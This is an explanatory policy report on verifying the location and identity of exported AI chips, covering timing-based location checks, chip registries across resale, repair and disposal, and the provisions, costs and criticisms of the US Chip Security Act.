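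Supporters of location checks often quote a precision of about 50 miles (80 km), as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does. That requires a reply within 0.8 ms from a landmark at most 80 km away. The B200 result shows that this precision is achievable, but the V100 result shows that it isn't guaranteed. Country-level checks in Malaysia need much less precision.

Estimates of cost and rollout time vary. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 60 of the servers English tried to buy. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms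 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years and describes the method as relatively imprecise.

Nvidia has not publicly disputed that the method can work. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company was exploring ways to extend its own version from Blackwell to Hopper and the older Ampere chips. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill to require location checks, said Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement the bill's safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". No written evidence supports Foster's account, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

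Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of checking a chip's location and found that only timing and physical inspections were at once verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that the researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing. The researchers still describe serious limitations and recommend inspections for following up suspicious results. The simulations depend on assumptions about how many smugglers would keep their chips connected, which nobody has been able to observe.

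### Chips that cannot answer

Some legitimate data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so their chips can never check in. CAIS Action Fund proposes on-site audits, or a certificate from an American company or its subsidiary that keeps secure control of the chips. A certificate is cheaper, but the registry would again depend on a signed statement. Chips in storage are harder to exempt from check-ins, because Company-1 allegedly used warehouses to hide its missing servers. The registry could let owners declare chips offline for a limited time and then require an inspection.

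Avellar and Grunewald suggest bringing chips to the inspector instead. BIS would pick random entries from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Data centers already handle chip replacements. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

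A smuggler could meet the deadline by fetching one module from Shenzhen, which is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive and would mean taking contraband through customs. Asking for 20 modules at once would make this much harder for the smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald would have staff compare serial numbers and check for swapped labels and replicas. A cryptographic challenge at the embassy would catch both, if the embassy had a server to run the modules in.

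### False alarms

Suppose 100,000 GPUs check in once a week and 1 percent of those with honest owners answer too slowly. Investigators would have about 1,000 false leads every week and would soon stop following them up.

The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends taking about 20 measurements at a time and using only the fastest. Even if half of all attempts were too slow, 20 independent attempts would all fail only about once in a million times. But real attempts aren't independent. If a cable breaks near Johor and traffic takes a longer route for a week, every server in the data center will fail every attempt. The plan is therefore also to compare results over hours or days before anyone raises an alarm.

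A week-long detour in network traffic still looks much like a move to a more distant building. Investigators can check whether other computers in the same data center also became slower to respond, which would point to a broken cable rather than a theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests having internet providers supply maps of their networks, which would help explain an unusual route. The cheapest remedy may be to add a second landmark close to any data center that often fails the location check.

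### Who would hold the data?

A registry's list of owners would reveal more than its location measurements. A location accurate to 50 km reveals little about a company whose data center is already public. But competitors would value a list showing that a cloud company has bought 20,000 GPUs, and from whom.

Under the scheme that CAIS Action Fund defends, companies receive the location data and tell the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance, but it also means Nvidia would decide whether to report a customer that sends no data, possibly one as large as Megaspeed. Nvidia has commercial means of making customers take part. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

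*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private design. The chip's security hardware contacts the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, and measures its distance from them. It then signs a statement that it is in an allowed area, without giving even a rough location. This design would need a trustworthy clock on the chip and better protection against physical attacks than existing GPUs have. If the chip later disappeared, investigators would also have less information about where it had been.

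IAPS left open whether chip makers or a government agency such as BIS should run the checks. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep the registry and chip makers run the landmarks. BIS has legal powers and no sales to protect, but it is short of staff, and foreign buyers may not want to send it their inventories. An independent auditor could instead hold the full registry and give BIS only the overdue entries, plus a random sample of the others. BIS could use the sample to test whether the auditor was reporting every overdue chip.

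## What happens to the trail when chips are repaired, resold or scrapped?

A registry that recorded server 4471 at its first sale would have to track it for many years. Some of its GPUs may fail and go back to Nvidia. The cloud company in Johor may sell the others to a broker, and a recycler may eventually shred them. Someone writes a record at each step, but usually to settle a bill or protect data rather than to show where the chips went.

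### The market for used GPUs

Operators that upgrade to newer chips sell the old ones to brokers or refurbishers, who test and repair them before resale. Companies that lease servers return them to the leasing firm, which finds another customer. If an owner goes bankrupt, a trustee or lender sells the machines to pay the owner's debts. Some resold hardware is nearly new. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips began arriving on the resale market in quantity in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short-term leases. A cancelled order can leave paper records that name a buyer who never took delivery.

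Nobody seems to have a reliable total for these sales, but some listings are very large. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The racks held 9,600 A100s, the generation before the H100. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that opened in July 2026 to match buyers of used chips with suppliers.

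Barkr, which sells valuations to lenders, valued used H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 each and used A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 in April 2026. The eBay racks, which also include 4,200 general-purpose processors, work out at only about $6,200 per A100. Laurent (2026) cautions in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that published figures are often asking prices and vary with the chips' condition and the seller.

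People also disagree about how long old chips stay worth running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued, using prices from December 2025, that too few buyers have the power and cooling to absorb the supply, so resale prices can't justify writing chips off over five or six years. The 2026 evidence mostly suggests that old chips hold their value better than that. Barkr's resale index reached a record in March. In August the cloud company CoreWeave said it had rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the model's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Barkr and CoreWeave both benefit when people think old chips hold their value, but a signed contract is fairly good evidence. A registry should probably plan to follow each chip for about ten years.

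### Repairing banned chips in China

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small Chinese companies that repair restricted Nvidia chips. Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly fix H100s. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. It now handles up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room that holds 256 servers. The other repairs up to 200 a month.

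The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the smaller one charges about a tenth of the chip's original price. The work is legal in China. Nvidia can't lawfully repair or replace restricted chips there, and it told Reuters that using them without its support was a "nonstarter". However, the workshops' orders suggest that many owners use them without that support.

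It is hard to estimate from these numbers how many chips smugglers have brought in. At full capacity the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and at that rate 17,000 to 42,000 chips would produce enough repairs to fill both firms' capacity. Staff at an American supercomputing center replaced 0.45 percent of their chips a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 1.9 million. Some of the A100s are also lawful imports, because Nvidia sold that model for more than two years before the September 2022 ban.

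Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. A warranty claim therefore gives Nvidia a serial number and an address long after the first sale. Holders of smuggled chips have good reason not to file a claim, so the repair workshops that keep these chips running also keep them out of Nvidia's returns records.

Returns can also put false information into the records. In an American case, the Justice Department proved that a group had sent Apple more than 6,000 counterfeit iPhones with copied serial numbers and received genuine phones in exchange. Someone could try the same with a dead GPU board labelled with the serial number of an H100 running in Shenzhen. Nvidia would presumably examine a $25,000 part more carefully than a shop examines a phone, but if the fraud worked, Nvidia's records would list the Shenzhen chip as returned.

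### Why the server's number stops describing its contents

The assembly record lists the eight modules that were in server 4471 when it left the factory, but later repairs can make that list wrong.

If honest repairs alone replace 0.45 percent of modules a year, the chance that an eight-GPU server still has all its original modules after five years is 0.9955⁴⁰, or about 83 percent. For a rack with 72 GPUs at that rate, the chance is about 20 percent. If the rate were 5 percent a year, 13 percent of eight-GPU servers would keep their full original set for five years.

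Suppose a technician in Johor replaces a GPU module in server 4471, and an investigator later finds the old module in Shenzhen. Using the assembly record, she traces it to that server, which is still in Johor with eight working GPUs. The cloud company appears to have sold the module and installed another to hide the sale. The repair record would clear the company, or at least show who collected the broken part.

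Repairers and resellers can also remove a chip from its circuit board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found Chinese repair shops that salvage valuable chips from dead boards and rebuild them, sometimes with more memory than Nvidia's own products have. It also includes an interview with a person in the United States who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships just the GPUs to Chinese companies. The label can then stay in the United States on the empty board, while a key fused into the silicon would go to China with the chip.

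### What the disposal papers prove

When a module leaves a data center for the last time, there may be up to four documents recording what happened to it. A return authorisation shows that the maker agreed to take back a part with a given serial number. It doesn't show that the part arrived, so an auditor also needs the returns center's receipt. A resale invoice shows who bought the equipment and for how much, but it may not list serial numbers, since "8 GPU servers, used" would be enough for the accounts.

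The data-wiping record is often the most detailed of the four. A sample certificate from Oracle gives the server's chassis number, the start and end times, and the model and serial number of each erased component, but it doesn't record what happened to the hardware afterward. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's guide to wiping data, is about making data infeasible to access, and a wiped server can still work perfectly. GPU memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so a company may have no reason to list the GPUs in the record.

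A certificate of destruction that lists serial numbers proves only that the signer claimed to have destroyed parts with those numbers on a certain date. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in a 2025 draft that disposal records show only that particular items went through the process. To learn whether anything went missing on the way to disposal, a company must also record each item when it arrives, when it leaves its last place of use and when it reaches the disposal site.

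The trail can break when equipment is scrapped, as it did at the American bank Morgan Stanley. *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* (Paben, 2022) reports that the bank's wealth management business hired a moving company in 2016 to remove 4,900 devices from two data centers. The mover first used a recycler that logged each device in a database open to the bank. It then switched to another buyer without telling the bank, and nobody at the bank was checking the database. The mover emailed what it called certificates of destruction, but these recorded only that the buyer had taken possession of the devices.

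In October 2017 a consultant in Oklahoma told the bank that he had bought its hard drives online and could read its data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that most of the devices were still missing. The certificates were not forged, and anyone who read them would have seen the problem. The bank's disposal failures, including those in a later project, have cost it more than $163 million.

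A dishonest recycler can resell devices and record them as destroyed. Apple sent about 577,000 devices to a Canadian firm, GEEP, for destruction between 2015 and 2017, and recorded their serial numbers. It later looked for those numbers on mobile networks and found that about 18 percent of the devices were in use, according to *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm* (Schwartz, 2020). Resource Recycling reports that they were active in China. GEEP denied wrongdoing and said three employees had created or altered papers to show destruction that never happened. No court had ruled on either side's claims when Schwartz wrote.

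A GPU could take the same route. Suppose a data center sends 100 failed modules to a recycler. The recycler's manager certifies that all 100 were shredded but sells 30 of them to an exporter. A workshop in Shenzhen then replaces each module's faulty part or moves its chip to a working board, and the modules go back into use.

There would be plenty of scrap to hide such modules in. VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026) forecasts 131,000 to 225,000 tonnes a year from AI servers by 2030, the weight of 0.9 to 1.6 million eight-GPU servers at about 140 kilograms each. Much American scrap already goes to Malaysia, a common stop for smuggled chips. A report covered by Fortune (2025) estimates that electronic waste may have made up about 6 percent of all US exports there from 2023 to 2025.

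### Retiring the record and keeping the key

With chip identity, the registry could track the chip itself through most of these changes. No registry does this today, so the rules below are only one possible design.

| Event | Serial number on the label | Chip's permanent key | What the registry should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician repairs a module | Same | Same | Date and repairer |
| Nvidia replaces a module | New | New | Old key as returned, new key as part of server 4471 |
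| Workshop moves a chip to another board | Other board's number | Same | New serial number beside the old key |
| Technician swaps modules between two servers | Same | Same | Changes to both servers' entries |
| Recycler shreds a module | Destroyed | No longer answers | Key as destroyed, kept on file |

A repaired module should have to sign a fresh random number before the registry marks it as active again. This would catch a workshop that returned a different GPU with the old label, but it wouldn't prove that the repair was good.

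When a chip is scrapped, the registry should mark its key as destroyed but leave its certificate valid. If the chip later responds to a check, its signature will identify it and the registry entry will show that somebody's paperwork was false. Revoking the certificate would be less useful, because a simple checking tool would then report only that the chip had failed. Chips should not be able to erase their own keys before disposal, because a smuggler could then erase the key of a working GPU and nobody could recognise it later.

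Recyclers could strengthen the entry by having each working module sign a cryptographic challenge just before it is shredded, while a witness from another company watches. The signature would tie the certificate to a particular chip instead of a label. Many scrapped modules are too broken to sign, so the witness would have to rely on their labels.

Apple's search worked because phones send identifiers to mobile networks when they connect. It missed devices that never connected, and GPUs in a private Chinese data center would be just as hard to find. A GPU recorded as destroyed is more likely to turn up when a second-hand buyer tests it, someone makes a warranty claim, or investigators seize a server and switch it on.

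Clerical errors will cause some alarms. If a recycler shreds 10,000 modules and staff enter the wrong identifier for 20, then 20 GPUs in honest operators' data centers will appear on the list of destroyed chips. The 20 that were actually shredded will show up as overdue. Investigators should look for such pairs before accusing anyone.

### Old chips and silent chips

The A100s on eBay predate Nvidia's attestation system. Their buyer would have to rely on labels and the driver's unsigned replies, or fingerprint the chips with a method that researchers have tested only on newer ones. H100s have keys, but many owners have never enrolled them anywhere. The registry could require enrolment at the next resale. If a fifth of the chips changed hands each year at random, about two thirds would be enrolled within five years (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Enrolment would show who held a chip from then on, but not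 who owned it earlier.

Chips can also outlive their maker's support. Without new firmware or a working revocation service, an inspector could still check an old chip's signature against a saved copy of Nvidia's root certificate, but she would have less reason to trust the signature over time because nobody would be fixing newly discovered flaws that might expose the chip's keys. Before support ended, Nvidia could give an independent body the root certificate, the last reference files and the list matching keys to modules.

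Chips that never connect again are the hardest case. The registry receives no check-ins from a shredded GPU or from a smuggled one kept offline, so it has to rely on the certificate of destruction to tell them apart. A smuggler could easily end the weekly check-ins by falsely reporting chips as scrapped.

The registry's staff could at least compare scrap rates. An operator with 8,000 GPUs would expect to lose about 36 a year at a rate of 0.45 percent, so a report of 400 would justify an inspection. Ten false reports would pass unnoticed, since the true number varies by about six from year to year. Staff should also question any report that a working H100 was shredded, since a broker would buy it for $25,000.

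### What second-hand buyers gain and lose

Lawful buyers have good reasons to want chip identity. Someone paying at least $200,000 for eight used H100s could have each chip sign a random number before paying. The test would expose counterfeits, and a buyer with access to the registry could also identify chips that had been reported missing or destroyed. If lenders registered their claims, the buyer could also check whether the seller had pledged the chips as collateral for a loan. The signature wouldn't show how heavily the previous owner had used the chips, which greatly affects their price.

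The same buyers could lose money if registration became a condition of resale or support. A bankrupt seller may have nobody to sign the transfer, and a small refurbisher may forget a deadline. If buyers paid 20 percent less for H100s with a lapsed registration, the owner of an eight-GPU server would lose $40,000 to $48,000. The registry should let a trustee sign for a bankrupt company, and let an owner renew a lapsed entry by showing proof of purchase and having the chips respond to a cryptographic challenge. Nvidia shouldn't decide these cases alone, because it sells new chips that compete with used ones.

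Strict rules could also help smugglers. Buyers in China don't need a valid registration, so if chips with lapsed registrations sold at a discount elsewhere, they would be cheaper to divert. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Eight A100s would cost about $50,000 at the eBay price, which leaves room for a profit. They would cost $80,000 to $120,000 at Barkr's prices, which leaves almost no profit, but a large enough discount for lapsed registrations could make smuggling them profitable again.

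## Should chip identity checks be required by law?

A registry works only if the companies that hold chips take part, and a company with something to hide will avoid it if it can. Nvidia can make some customers install tracking software, but it chooses which ones and can change its mind. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would take that choice away from Nvidia. The bill began in May 2025 as a requirement for location checks on exported AI chips, but later versions would let the Commerce Department accept site visits or signed company statements instead.

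### The bill of May 2025

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill with seven colleagues from both parties. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) notes that the bill's Democratic co-lead, Bill Foster of Illinois, is a former physicist who has designed chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced a similar bill the week before.

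The main provision of the *Chip Security Act*, as drafted by Huizenga (2025), would give Commerce 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

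Commerce would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally, which comes close to a kill switch. The version Huizenga offered in June 2026 omits this.

The 2025 bill did not explicitly require chips to prove their identity, but most companies would probably have used the chip's key to meet the bill's location requirement, because checking a chip's location over a network is unreliable if another computer can respond in its place.

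### What changed in 2026

An August 2025 amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) set a longer deadline of a year but still required chips to have a mechanism that permitted location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee dropped that requirement in the version it approved on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes enough of the March version to compare all three.

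| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report diversion and tampering | Commerce must require reports when a check fails | Commerce may require such reports |
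| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's place and end user | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but one strengthened it. The 2025 version let Commerce demand information for its record only from licence holders. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A server maker might have to disclose which modules it put in each server, and a registry would need that information.

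The June text covers only products for AI data centers, so it leaves out gaming cards. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, where Hsu's shell company made its purchases. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and several other conditions held, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### How companies could comply on paper

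Under the June text, a "chip security mechanism" can be any of the following:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved site.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.
- Location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server.
- Any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

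An attestation here is a company's signed statement and has nothing to do with a chip signing a random number.

Suppose Commerce accepts yearly inventories in Malaysia. The cloud company in Johor could meet the wording of the first option by hiring an auditor to compare the labels on its servers with a list of serial numbers and sign a report. An American company with a data center next door could send Commerce a yearly statement instead. Both companies would comply using methods older than AI chips, without a cryptographic check of any GPU's identity.

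Commerce would still have to conclude that these methods allow "reliable verification". That would be hard to defend for a count of labels, given what prosecutors say happened when Supermicro's auditors counted 2,107 units at Company-1. For company statements, the text requires an American company to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, but the company itself certifies this. The text doesn't repeat this requirement for other organisations that Commerce considers reliable.

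Commerce could fix much of this in its regulations by requiring auditors to arrive unannounced, switch on a random sample of servers and have the GPUs sign a fresh number. Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who compared ways of checking a chip's location, recommend that BIS at first accept any method that meets their standards. Those standards would rule out video inspections and inventory software.

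### Progress in the defence bill

The act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add three export control measures to the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

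In early December, the Chip Security Act was still only a candidate for the final package. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Politico considered this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman expected negotiators to release the final text that month.

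If the president signed the June wording into law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The final regulations and the requirement would both be due by the end of 2027. Companies might therefore have only three months after the proposal to prepare, and could learn the final details on the day they had to comply.

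Some opponents object to using the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants Congress to pass it without measures that would harm the chip industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route leaves too little debate about the act's side effects. This complaint is reasonable even though the committee vote was unanimous, because the act could affect data centers in every foreign country that buys American AI chips.

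### Why supporters want a requirement

Supporters start with the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the value of the AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. It also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who worried that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staffing shortages at BIS, which has few people to look for the rest. Automatic checks could show officers which data centers are most worth visiting. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers expect such checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, though they think no one can know how much smuggling this would deter.

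Supporters also argue that the hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100s and newer data center chips can sign messages, and developers have demonstrated location checks with H100s. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) calls the act a practical way to find out where the chips go. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns on national security, endorsed the act the day before the committee vote.

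A law would also protect companies that check their chips from losing sales to those that don't. If only Nvidia required tracking, a buyer who disliked it could order from AMD, an American rival. The act would cover both companies' controlled data center chips.

Nvidia has long played down chip smuggling to China. According to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of it, but acknowledged it under oath in December 2026. Two months earlier, Nvidia had said that governments and media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing capacity. But Epoch AI estimates that public allegations alone amount to 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 if all of them are true.

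### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster disputes this. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting the tools voluntarily. His account is weak evidence by itself because he has nothing in writing and is one of the bill's main sponsors.

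Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence at overseas neoclouds is better evidence, since the company is unlikely to require software it thinks can't work. The decision supports Foster on newer chips whose owners cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would catch an owner who was trying to cheat.

The industry association is right that nobody has publicly tested signed location checks across hundreds of thousands of chips. A year may be too short to build such a system and deal with its false alarms. But infeasibility is a poor objection to the current bill as a whole, because a company that can't time its chips' replies could ask Commerce to accept audits instead.

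### Backdoors, kill switches and the H20

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number.

Under the June text, the act may not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The act wouldn't oblige Commerce to require these mechanisms, but it doesn't plainly ban Commerce from doing so. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the text when it claims that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. If Congress wants a ban, it could write that Commerce "may not require" such mechanisms.

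R Street Institute argues that opening a network path to the part of the chip that holds its attestation keys would make that area vulnerable. Engineers designed the area to protect data from the server's operator and other outsiders. R Street also warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or manipulate network delays.

The first risk depends heavily on the design. The server's main processor can pass messages to the GPU, as it already does for attestation, so the GPU may not need its own network connection. Any new firmware could still contain a flaw, and one bad update could affect every chip that installed it. An attack on the landmarks would mostly cause missed checks, which would inconvenience honest operators but not expose their data.

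Chinese officials have treated even the proposal as a threat. In summer 2025 they summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China under earlier export limits. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators, citing unnamed American experts, claimed Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable chips. They also mentioned the American lawmakers' call for tracking.

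The act does not exempt chips sold lawfully to China, so it would cover the H200s that President Trump decided to allow. Commerce could choose a different mechanism for China, but Chinese buyers may object to American auditors as much as to American landmark servers.

### What would it cost?

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that under the March version of the bill, BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. The total would be $12 million through 2031, which Congress would still have to provide.

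The Congressional Budget Office's estimate leaves out most of what companies would spend on security mechanisms, because federal budget rules don't treat export licence conditions as mandates on private companies. It counts only the duty of companies without licences to provide information. The office expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which a private mandate is considered expensive.

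The table uses published figures where they exist and rough calculations elsewhere. The calculations assume that BIS staff cost the same as in CBO's estimate, and that 50 engineers, at $500,000 each, would spend a year on firmware for a million chips.

| Measure | Published figure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| BIS staff to run the act | 10 people at $240,000 a year | $2.4 million a year |
| Landmark servers | 39 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each | $1 million to $12.5 million a year |
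| Hand count of Megaspeed's 17,000 servers | None | $390,000 for 360 days' work, before travel |
| Registering 125,000 new servers a year | None | $1.4 million a year at five minutes per server |
| Developing the firmware | None | $25 million once, or $25 per chip |
| Updating an eight-GPU server already in use | None | $16 in lost rent for an hour offline |
| Replacing eight H100s to add new circuits | $25,000 or more per used chip | At least $200,000 |

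These figures are a reason to prefer software and firmware over new hardware. R Street, drawing on CSET's report, says that signing the answers in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure. Signing them in new hardware is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already sold, so CSET prefers firmware. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks. A100s, which predate Nvidia's attestation system, would probably need inspections.

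Even if firmware development cost ten times as much, it would add only $250 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Lost sales could matter much more. An order for 64 servers at the price English agreed to pay is worth about $14.5 million, which is more than the largest landmark network in the table costs to run for a year.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

A cloud company in Brazil might reasonably prefer a Chinese chip to an American one that reports its location. CSIS asks whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology if Congress required such mechanisms. Buyers would also know that a future Congress could require more.

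Supporters reply that broad export restrictions also drive buyers away. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a ban works only if it covers every country that might help smugglers, which pushes honest buyers in those countries towards foreign suppliers. Location checks could let BIS approve larger sales there. The Center for AI Safety adds that buyers have few alternatives, since Huawei can produce only about 200,000 AI chips a year. That argument will weaken as Chinese production grows.

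The bill doesn't guarantee buyers anything in return for accepting checks. Commerce would only have to tell Congress whether it recommended looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. In November 2026 BIS instead tightened the rules by requiring licences for five countries. A Malaysian company that needed a licence and also had to install tracking software would have good reason to look at other suppliers. It might welcome the software if installing it cut the wait for a licence from six months to two weeks.

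### Random audits and licences to operate

Rehman, a blogger who admits he or she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. Inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect them. Improved mechanisms could also take four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Rehman wants the record of chips to be compulsory too.

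The first objection is serious, as the staged audit at Company-1 suggests, but nothing in the bill prevents Commerce from ordering surprise visits. A compulsory record would help most with resales, because Commerce can't compare a chip's owner or location with a record it never made.

Foster wants the law to require licences as well as tracking. Before the Chip Security Act reached the House, he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. That same month, he proposed time-limited licences for GPUs in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). The House bill required tracking but left out the licences. Foster now says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect.

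There is no legal text yet, but each GPU in server 4471, for example, might hold a signed licence that expires after 30 days. To renew it, the GPU would sign a fresh number and pass a location check, and the licensing authority would send back a new licence. If someone moved the server to Shenzhen, the renewal would fail and the GPUs would stop working within a month. A smuggler could no longer avoid the checks by keeping the server offline.

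The GPU would need a clock that its owner can't turn back and firmware that won't run without a licence. Mistakes would also be much more disruptive than with tracking. If one renewal in 1,000 failed, an operator with 8,000 GPUs would lose eight every month until someone fixed the problem. A large training run can stop when a single chip fails.

The American government could also shut down a foreign data center by refusing to renew its licences. Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of having roughly this power in 2025, and friendly governments might object to it as well. The Chip Security Act would not prevent Congress from creating this power later, because its clause on kill switches limits only how that act may be interpreted.
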